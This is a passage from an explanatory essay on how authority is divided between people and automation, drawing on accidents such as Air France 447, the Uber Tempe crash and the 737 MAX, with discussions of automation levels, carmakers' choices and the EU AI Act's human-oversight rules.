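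The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, without stating the cause. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident bureau, includes in its sequence of events the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. AVweb reports that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They would have had little chance to practise on ordinary flights, because aircraft at cruising height fly so close together vertically that the rules require equipment to hold altitude automatically.

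The stall warning made things worse. The computers treated readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was in its deepest stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

This autopilot had switched itself off, so nobody can say what it would have done without the pilots. But the blocked tubes recovered within about a minute, and a simpler function or a crew that held the nose and engine power roughly where they were would probably have brought the aircraft through. Some later aircraft depend less on the pilots when airspeed readings fail. The Boeing 787, for example, can calculate a substitute airspeed from other measurements.

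On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, but the handover was unannounced and lasted one second. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

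| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an imminent collision and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
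| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would keep walking. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though the company trained its drivers to expect them.

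Uber had suppressed braking because it feared false activations. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up too abruptly, the system waited one second to check the hazard and let the driver take over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. If the allowed braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

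The design could work only if the driver had already seen the danger, because one second is less than most drivers need to react to something new. By rough arithmetic, a car that braked at 7 m/s² from when the system detected the emergency would have hit the woman at about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later dropped the suppression and quadrupled that limit.

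The standard Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 ways the woman might have moved, with its own brake active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but independent track tests also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

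The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. This driver had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television show. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the video. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, so the remaining person had to both watch the road and record unusual events.

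Removing the safety driver without changing the software would not have prevented the collision, because she touched the wheel too late. The pedestrian would probably have survived without Uber's system, since either an ordinary driver or Volvo's automatic braking could have avoided the crash. If Uber had planned to run the car with nobody in the driver's seat, its engineers could not have justified suppressing the brakes in the hope that somebody would take over.

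### Automation that acted against the crew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read 21 degrees too high because a workshop had made an error while overhauling it. According to SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation, if a pilot countered MCAS and the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees after five seconds to push the nose down again.

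The captain held the aircraft at about 5,000 feet for several minutes by countering each push, while the first officer searched for the right procedure. AirInsight reports that the captain then handed over the controls, and that the aircraft entered its final dive within seconds. It crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Five months later, the same function activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 after another false sensor reading. This crew had more information, because Boeing had told pilots after the first crash to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. They did so, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

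The Lion Air crew's manuals and training did not cover MCAS. A single sensor made the control column shake and the speed and altitude readings disagree, which distracted the crew from the movement of the tail. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and could not check its false reading against the sensor on the other side.

Boeing's safety analysis had relied on the pilots to protect against such a fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the company assumed a crew would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds. It therefore did not rate the failure as serious enough to require a more rigorous analysis, which might have exposed the design's problems. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the three-second figure came from Federal Aviation Administration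 guidance and that Boeing had not looked at repeated false activations in the simulator.

Three seconds may be reasonable for a pilot who already knows what is wrong and has to counter it once. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times, but the crew had not diagnosed the problem, and the analysis had included no time for diagnosis.

The Lion Air aircraft would have crashed sooner without its crew. The crew could almost certainly have landed it if it had not had MCAS, despite false warnings and slightly different handling in steep turns and climbs. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits the push so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back.

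### Sorting the results

| Accident | Same machine, nobody able to intervene | Same people, no such machine | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Reactor probably survives the first half hour | No better | Remove the person from one function for a limited time |
| Überlingen | Aircraft pass safely | Aircraft pass safely | Settle beforehand whose instruction prevails |
| Air France 447 | Unknown, because the autopilot had disengaged | A practised crew probably copes | Redesign the handover |
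| Tempe | Same crash | Probably no death | Redesign the automation and the handover |
| 737 MAX | Earlier crash | Probably no crash | Remove or redesign the automation |

Only Three Mile Island gives fairly direct support for removing a person, and only from the decision to stop the emergency pumps. Überlingen supports removing the controller's influence once TCAS has issued its advice, but controllers still resolve most conflicts before TCAS issues any.

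In the Air France 447, Tempe and 737 MAX accidents, the designers had dealt with a weakness in the machine by relying on a person to respond within seconds, although nobody had shown that ordinary crews or drivers could do so. Investigations of US Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 raised similar questions. The third premise of the argument for removing humans, that something can contain the harm when the machine fails, was false in these systems even though a person was present.

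Sorting these accidents involves judgement. Air France 447 could be classified as human error because the copilots did not use an existing procedure. So could Tempe, because the NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Both classifications are accurate but incomplete, because a designer needs to know which change would prevent the next accident of this kind. Replacing one copilot or driver with another would leave the same short handover in place.

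### The failures that nobody investigates

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Fortune (2018) quotes Roger Cox, a retired accident investigator, who wanted to know "why one crew was able to cope" and the next was not. If the second flight had also landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard of either.

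Accident files have a selection bias because they contain only the cases in which every safeguard failed, including the person. They leave out the occasions on which human supervisors succeeded, so a reader who learns about supervisors only from accidents will conclude that they always fail.

Suppose a machine develops 1,000 dangerous faults and its operators correct 990 of them. Investigators will study the ten resulting accidents and may find a human error in each. If the company then removes the operators and changes nothing else, the same number of faults will cause 1,000 accidents.

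For two more of the five accidents, investigators found earlier cases of the same fault. The BEA studied 13 occasions on which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and the crew kept the aircraft flying each time. Adding Flight 447 gives one failure in 14, or about 7 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about a third. The sample is also not random, because investigators searched for these cases after a crash, and crews may never have reported others.

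In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did. After about 20 minutes they worked out what had happened and closed a second valve, and the reactor was not damaged. The plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel produced much less heat and the crew had more time to correct the mistake. The case supports arguments both for and against human control, since the operators made the error and then corrected it.

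Incident records can have the same bias. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in the 18 months before Tempe. In one, a driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Without the parked car, the driver's intervention would probably not have been listed.

The bias also works against machines. When an autopilot corrects a gust or TCAS separates two aircraft, there is no accident to investigate. To compare people with machines, an assessor therefore needs to count the occasions on which each had to act, including the successes. Near-miss reports and recordings of ordinary operation come closer to this than accident reports do. If the faults are too rare or too poorly recorded to count, the assessor has to rely on staged failures.

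Accident reports are still the best evidence of how a failure unfolds. One crash is enough to show that a trained crew can fail to recover from a false reading by a single sensor, but not how often that will happen.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea partly from Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' and pilots' mistakes.

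Only the safety driver faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Most people would probably hold the driver partly responsible. Company policy banned phones at the wheel, and she had completed three weeks of training. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

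But the NTSB also found that Uber had no adequate safeguards against complacency, which it called a well-known consequence of automation. It criticised the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo brake, the rare video checks and the decision to drop the second crew member. The driver had no say in any of these, and a court judging her conduct had little reason to examine them, so the legal consequences fell on the person least able to prevent another crash.

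Blame for an accident can extend beyond the person closest to it. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision murdered the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, over their part in the working conditions on the night of the collision.

The moral crumple zone gives an organisation a poor reason to keep a supervisor. A person who can't realistically intervene adds little safety, but may still reduce the company's exposure when something goes wrong. An assessor can check for this by asking what the supervisor would have to notice, how many seconds they would have and whether the controls would let them act. If an attentive person would usually fail, the supervisor's main function is to take the blame.

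## Choosing how much authority to leave with a person

A supervisor who cannot react within one second to save a pedestrian may still be able to approve a lane change or cancel a false alarm. Designers have at least six ways to divide authority over a decision, and each requires something different from the person. The table lists them from least to most machine authority.

| The machine | Time the person needs | What the person must do well | Example |
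|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Enough to notice, understand, decide and act | Look at the display at the right moment | A cockpit display of nearby aircraft |
| Warns | Enough to understand, decide and act | Respond to real warnings despite false ones | Honeywell's runway alert |
| Acts on consent | Enough to check the proposal and answer | Answer promptly and refuse bad proposals | A BMW that changes lane when the driver confirms |
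| Acts unless vetoed | Enough to check the plan and refuse | Refuse bad actions | A smartwatch that calls for help after a fall |
| Acts but allows an override | None beforehand, but enough afterwards to undo the action | Recognise a wrong action and leave correct ones alone | A car's automatic emergency brake |
| Acts with no override | None | Nothing while the function runs | An airbag |

Asking a person for consent works well when the decision can wait. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW system that drives hands-off on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lane when the driver confirms with their gaze. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stays in its lane, which does little harm. But a driver can glance without noticing the car behind, so the system still has to check for traffic itself.

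Consent and veto differ in what happens when nobody answers. Apple's smartwatch calls the emergency services if it detects a hard fall and the wearer then lies still for about a minute, unless the wearer cancels. A consent rule would not work here, because the wearer may be unconscious.

The loss formula gives a rough way to choose between a consent rule and a veto rule. In 100,000 occasions, the hypothetical machine acted correctly 98 times and needlessly 999 times. If the supervisor never answers, a consent rule blocks the 98 correct actions along with the needless ones, while a veto rule allows all of them. In that case, consent is better only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false activation.

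An override lets a person intervene only after the automation has acted. A driver may be able to cut short needless automatic braking before the car stops, but cannot prevent the first jolt. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of the impact, too fast for an override to be useful. Engineers must decide how to balance misses against false activations before the car goes on sale.

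### The four stages of a task

Most functions involve more than one decision, and the machine can have more authority over some parts than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

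TCAS automates the first three stages by detecting nearby aircraft, predicting whether their paths conflict and choosing a climb or descent. In most aircraft the pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but the Airbus autopilot automates that stage too.

Automating the first two stages tends to reduce situation awareness less than automating later ones, because the person still has to work out what to do. A pilot who sees a conflict on a display and must choose a response has to think about where both aircraft are heading. A pilot told to climb can obey without thinking about this. Designers usually want that when seconds count, but it leaves the pilot less prepared if the instruction is wrong.

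This tendency has exceptions, and the experiments that Onnasch pooled give it only limited support. A display that filters out clutter can also filter out a real aircraft, leaving the person unable to analyse it.

According to de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, Parasuraman and colleagues considered more automation justified, even beyond analysis, when it does little harm to human performance, when it is reliable and when its errors have minor consequences. Emergency braking does not meet the last condition but can still be worth automating, because the alternative is often a crash.

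### Whether to skip the middle

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) reject most of the options between manual control and full automation because of the out-of-the-loop problem. They propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which the person stays in active control until automation can take over the whole task with perfect reliability. They make an exception for small sub-tasks that people perform without thinking or cannot perform at all, such as traction control.

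A hypothetical example shows how having a person supervise automation can be worse than either manual control or full automation. Suppose a manual driver crashes once every 800,000 km, and a supervised car crashes whenever the automation fails and the driver does not catch the failure.

| Machine fails once in | Share of failures the driver catches | Supervised car crashes once in |
|---|---|---|
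| 10,000 km | 99% | 1,000,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 80% | 500,000 km |
| 1,000,000 km | 50% | 2,000,000 km |

The machine in the middle row is ten times as reliable as the one above it, yet the car crashes twice as often because the driver misses 20 percent of failures instead of 1 percent. Improving the machine makes the supervised car less safe whenever the share of failures the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. If vigilance fell less as the machine improved, the car would not become less safe, and there would be no reason to skip the middle level of reliability.

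The last row also counts against Young and Stanton's demand for perfection, because that machine would crash once in 1,000,000 km with nobody watching, which is already better than the manual driver. Their principle is more convincing if "perfect" becomes "better than the best realistic arrangement of people". It can also apply before a machine can drive everywhere. Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to take several decades, but Waymo already runs driverless taxis within a limited operating envelope.

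The strongest objection is that waiting forgoes safety gains. Young and Stanton cite models by Kalra and Groves (2017) in which releasing automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers saves hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such figures may ignore the harm caused when people supervise automation poorly, and that the same sensors could help drivers in the meantime. For example, a car could tell the driver how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing instead of controlling the speed.

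This reply works for drivers who misjudge a gap but are paying attention. It works much less well for those who are asleep, drunk or looking at a phone, and warnings had already failed to save many F-16 pilots. The objection is therefore strong for functions like emergency braking, which act briefly and otherwise leave the driving to the driver. It is weaker for systems that steer for hours, because their benefit depends on how well the driver supervises.

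Some experiments contradict Young and Stanton's view that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems for system performance". In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, people dealt with more moving targets when the computer carried out actions they had chosen than when they did everything by hand. Adding computer help with strategy reduced the gain.

In a later experiment, reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and how long it lasted. Changing the division of work during a task is called *adaptive automation*. People did a control task and a monitoring task at once, and the researchers automated the control task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Low levels of automation produced the best performance on the control task. Intermediate levels, at which the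 computer took part in decisions, improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. Longer automated periods helped people with the monitoring task.

Young and Stanton cite this experiment as support for limiting automation, although Kaber and Endsley concluded that it generally favoured intermediate and adaptive automation. The results partly support both readings. Modest help with carrying out actions improved performance, and temporarily handing over the control task freed attention for other things, but greater awareness did not lead to better control.

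The wider evidence on adaptive automation is encouraging but weak. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found moderate gains in performance (g of about 0.35) and slightly smaller gains in safety-related measures such as recovery from failures (about 0.30), compared with fixed automation or manual control. These figures are approximate, and none of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Johnson also says that intermediate levels of automation improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but Kaber and Endsley did not report that gain.

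Adaptive automation makes most sense when a person's workload rises and falls, as a controller's does between quiet spells and sudden rushes. The person needs to see when control shifts to or from the machine and be able to reverse the shift. Adaptive automation offers less protection against a machine that fails without notice, because nothing triggers the return of control in time.

### Sharing the controls

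A person can also stay involved by performing the same task at the same time as the machine. This is called *shared control*, as opposed to *traded control*, in which they take turns. A car with shared steering applies a gentle force to the wheel, which the driver can follow or resist without switching the system off.

De Winter and colleagues present the arguments for and against shared steering as a debate. David Abbink argues that drivers who feel through the wheel how the automation is steering stay engaged and notice its mistakes. In one simulator study, a sensor failed just before a bend. All the drivers who had been supervising the automation left the road, while those who had been sharing the steering stayed on it.

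Joost de Winter replies that shared steering adds little in ordinary driving and keeps human error in the system. On a narrow simulated road, shared steering reduced the average distance from the lane's centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. But drivers also went faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106 km/h, which could cancel the benefit.

De Winter's best evidence concerns emergency steering. In another simulator study, shared steering led to many collisions with a pedestrian even when the machine steered correctly, because the driver still had to help steer. From these results, de Winter estimates that if the machine steered correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

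The estimate covers only emergencies, which are far rarer than ordinary driving. A machine that wrongly swerves while the steering wheel is disconnected could do great harm, so a fair comparison would also need the false-activation rate.

Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third participant, hypothesizes that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control would work better where the machine can predict its limits, give long notice and bring the car to safety by itself, as on some motorways. Shared control would work better where the limits are unclear and failures arrive suddenly. Petermeijer adds that there is little evidence that a driver with hands on the wheel stays mentally engaged. The Volvo track experiment, in which keeping hands on the wheel made no difference, supports that doubt, although those drivers were only touching the wheel and not steering with the car.

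### What carmakers chose

Google began with supervised automation and later abandoned it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, describes a trial in autumn 2012 in which employees used self-driving Lexus cars on the motorway part of their commute. They had signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them, but one still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

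The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It cited a study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. It decided instead to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because such cars could also carry people who cannot drive.

This is a company's own account of its strategy, with no figures for how often people stopped paying attention, but it agrees with the track experiments and closely follows the cliff-edge principle. The company skipped supervised automation for customers, but test drivers still had to watch the cars while engineers improved them. The crash in Tempe showed how badly that stage can go when a company does not manage it.

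Mercedes and BMW tried *conditional automation*, which the industry calls level 3. The driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 2 the driver supervises throughout, and at level 4 the car needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for. According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), a driver using Mercedes's Drive Pilot could check a phone but had to be ready to resume control within ten seconds. BMW's system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h.

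At that speed a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. People in Lu's experiment needed about that long to reconstruct a traffic scene, but the slowest drivers in Waymo's example took longer. The car must therefore drive safely throughout the ten seconds, and international rules for such systems require it to stop itself if the driver does not respond. A system that can do both reliably needs the driver mainly to continue the journey. One that cannot still depends on the driver to prevent a crash, as Uber's test car did, although it gives the driver longer to respond.

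Both companies have now withdrawn these systems. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop its version from the 7 Series that April. Their reasons were largely commercial. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and low demand for the 6,000-euro option. The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence that drivers could not take over safely.

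Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Mercedes now intends to go straight to level 4, which its technology chief does not expect in a production car until after 2030. In the meantime both companies are expanding level 2, so their customers will have to supervise the automation, a job Google decided not to give its own customers. A driver supervising at 130 km/h may have to act with no warning, which is harder than taking over at 60 km/h with ten seconds' notice. The driver also stays legally responsible, whereas at level 3 much of that responsibility passes to the manufacturer.

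Volkswagen is still pursuing conditional automation. It has a permit to test a level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars with it in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

### Whether a pilot may exceed the computer's limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about the last step of the ladder, from an action that a person can override to one that nobody can. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the flight computers in an Airbus set hard limits. The pilot can fly freely within them, but cannot make a manoeuvre that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. In a Boeing, the limits are soft, and the system warns the pilot, who can override the warning and exceed them.

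The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would normally allow. The manoeuvre tore pieces off the tail, but the aircraft landed. Because it had levelled off at about 9,500 feet, a gentler recovery might also have worked, so the case is weaker evidence for soft limits than it first appears.

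The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can pull back as hard as possible without calculating how hard to pull. But the limits depend on accurate sensor readings. In 2008, false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back, but reported that the aircraft did not respond at first.

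The best-known accidents are poor tests of either philosophy. Air France 447 had already lost the usual Airbus protection against stalling when its crew stalled it. Kahn and colleagues argue that Boeing may have violated its own principles in the 737 MAX by not explaining MCAS properly to pilots. They conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and pilots understand it.

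A hard limit is easiest to justify when the boundary is physical and well understood, several independent sensors confirm it, and crossing it would almost never help. If the sensors disagree, the automation has to stop enforcing the limit, and pilots need training to fly the aircraft without it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

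The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so a system that acts by itself may comply if a person can stop it. Removing the operator entirely is harder to reconcile with the text. High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft because they have their own approval laws, and the Act excludes military systems.

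As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone planning around Article 14 should check the date in the current consolidated text.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot deliver the supervision these policies assume. In Green's view, the policies can then do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that bought it to the staff who use it.

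Green was writing about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, where the supervisor usually has minutes or days. The criticism applies more strongly to a control loop that allows only seconds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but accept that it is sometimes not humanly possible and that poor designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose adding slower layers, in which engineers and compliance officers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. These layers can continue after the operator is taken out of the loop, but they cannot stop an individual accident.

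Article 14 partly answers Green's objection by naming automation bias and requiring that oversight be effective. But telling supervisors about a bias does not remove it, as the Volvo drivers who crashed after instruction showed. Green would require an agency to justify using a system before adopting it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. If staged failures showed that supervisors rarely catch the system's errors, the agency would have to change the oversight or give up the system.

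## Decisions that a person should keep

An assessor can stage only the failures that somebody has thought of. Much of the case for keeping a person concerns the others, and decisions that organisations are reluctant to hand over even to a good machine. Five conditions can make a person worth keeping although the machine is faster and, on average, more accurate:

- The situation lies outside the operating envelope and the machine cannot tell.
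- The machine's sensors are wrong in a way that a person can cross-check.
- The choice is between aims that nobody has ranked in advance.
- The action cannot be undone.
- One fault can strike a whole fleet at once.

Each condition is open to an objection, usually that better engineering would do the same job. Each also depends on the person being able to help, which requires information that the machine is not using, enough time, current skills and the authority to act.

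### How often airline crews fix malfunctions

Airlines have unusually good data on what people do when flights end safely, because trained observers ride along on ordinary flights and record the problems that crews meet. In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and the industry used observations from 9,155 such flights worldwide. Crews had to manage a malfunction on 20 percent of them, bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent, and only one in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight computer.

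*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, calculates that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. Between 2007 and 2016, airlines worldwide made about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident. Human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents, according to figures that the NASA researchers Holbrook and Null collected. At 80 percent, there is one such accident in about 786,000 flights. The calculation counts an intervention on a fifth of those flights, which gives about 157,000.

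Most of those malfunctions would never have led to a crash, so the figure does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. It is more useful as a break-even point. If removing the crew prevented every accident involving human error, and the only new accidents came from malfunctions that needed a person, flying would become safer only if fewer than one malfunction in 157,000 needed a person. If one in 1,000 did, there would be an accident every 5,000 flights, more than 100 times the present rate. The observers did not estimate the share of malfunctions that need a person, and a machine that could work through the checklists itself would reduce it.

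The working group also found evidence against relying on pilots. It reviewed 26 accidents and found manual flying errors in over 60 percent of them and pilots who were out of the control loop in over 50 percent. Malfunctions played a part in only 15 percent of the accidents, but in over half of 20 serious incidents that did not end in an accident. This fits the view that crews usually cope with malfunctions. The group chose events that involved flight-path automation, so these percentages are not rates for flying in general.

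Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that any estimate of an autonomous aircraft's safety is incomplete until somebody has counted what people do right. An assessor could start by counting how many malfunctions on ordinary flights had a checklist that fully applied, since those are the easiest to hand over to automation.

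### Situations that nobody planned for

Designers test a machine against the operation they imagine, which may differ from the real one. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent stayed within 300 feet vertically and a mile to either side of the published arrival path throughout. The crews may have had good reasons to deviate, such as avoiding storms, but an aircraft designed only for the published path would still spend much of its time off it.

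The engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings added expertise to this scale, and would assign uncertain situations to people and well-defined ones to machines.

| Level | What the person does | Example from flying | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Corrects small errors almost automatically | Holding height and speed | Automate if the sensors are reliable |
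| Rule | Recognises a situation and follows a procedure | Responding to an engine warning light | Consider automating if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Reasons from an understanding of the system | Choosing the Hudson River over an airport | Let the machine organise and filter the data |
| Expertise | Applies knowledge in very different conditions | Handling a failure unlike earlier ones | Keep the person, with the machine's help |

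Uncertainty tends to rise from the top of the table to the bottom. At the skill level a machine has the advantage because it does not tire or have the half-second lag between a person's senses and muscles. At the rule level it follows procedures more consistently than a person, but it may choose the wrong one if its model of the situation is wrong. Route-planning software, for example, weighs only the variables its designers included, so it may send a vehicle towards an accident it has no information about. Cummings cites an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search. Letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50 percent over the automation alone.

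Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers, but this is no longer true. The level of reasoning a task requires is therefore a weaker reason to keep a person in the loop than it was then. Uncertainty is still a good reason, because even a machine that reasons well cannot account for facts it does not have.

The advice to give uncertain situations to people also depends on having experts who have dealt with uncertainty before. Cummings points out that a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures. Reliable automation produces more pilots of the first kind. Cummings attributes the loss of Air France 447 partly to this lack of expertise, since its pilots did not know how to cope with the uncertainty created by iced-up sensors.

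A British Airways Boeing 777 approaching London Heathrow in January 2008 shows what a capable crew can add. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) describes how ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines less than a minute before landing, a situation investigators called unprecedented. The automatic throttle had commanded more power, but the engines did not deliver it. The captain partly retracted the wing flaps, which reduced drag and extended the glide enough to clear an antenna. The aircraft came down about 1,000 feet short of the runway, and all 152 people aboard survived.

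Engineers can program that response now that they know about the fault, but the next unprecedented fault will be different. A machine that detects unfamiliar readings can move to a safe state without interpreting them, but an aircraft a minute from landing has no safe state. The case for a person is therefore strongest where the machine can neither detect that a situation is beyond its capabilities nor stop. Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews had prevented something worse, so the collection shows that people can do this but gives little indication of how often they do.

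### Sensors that a person can cross-check

In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down. One of the three units that supply those computers with data had begun sending false spikes two minutes before the first dive, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

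Sarter and colleagues report that the autopilot had disconnected and the crew were hearing contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments. The aircraft dropped 650 feet in the first dive and 400 feet in a second less than three minutes later. The crew returned it to its assigned height within 20 seconds each time. The captain then kept flying by hand instead of engaging the second autopilot, came down in wide turns in case the aircraft dived again, and landed at Learmonth. The dives injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

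The crew could not have prevented the injuries. FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, reports that the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone without a seat belt at the ceiling. Flying by hand did not put the captain fully in charge either, because the computers still enforce their limits with the autopilot off, according to an official briefing quoted in *Qantas A330 Emergency Landing in Learmonth*, a pilots' forum thread. But the crew worked out which instruments to trust and landed an aircraft that might dive again. Nobody knows whether an A330 without pilots would have done the same.

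The correct data were already on board, because two of the three units were working. Better software would have rejected the spikes from the third. Airbus's computers compared the units, but a defect let spikes through when they came in a rare pattern. After a redesign, the investigators said that the same type of accident would not happen again. Engineers should fix known sensor faults this way, because software can compare three readings in milliseconds and a person needs much longer.

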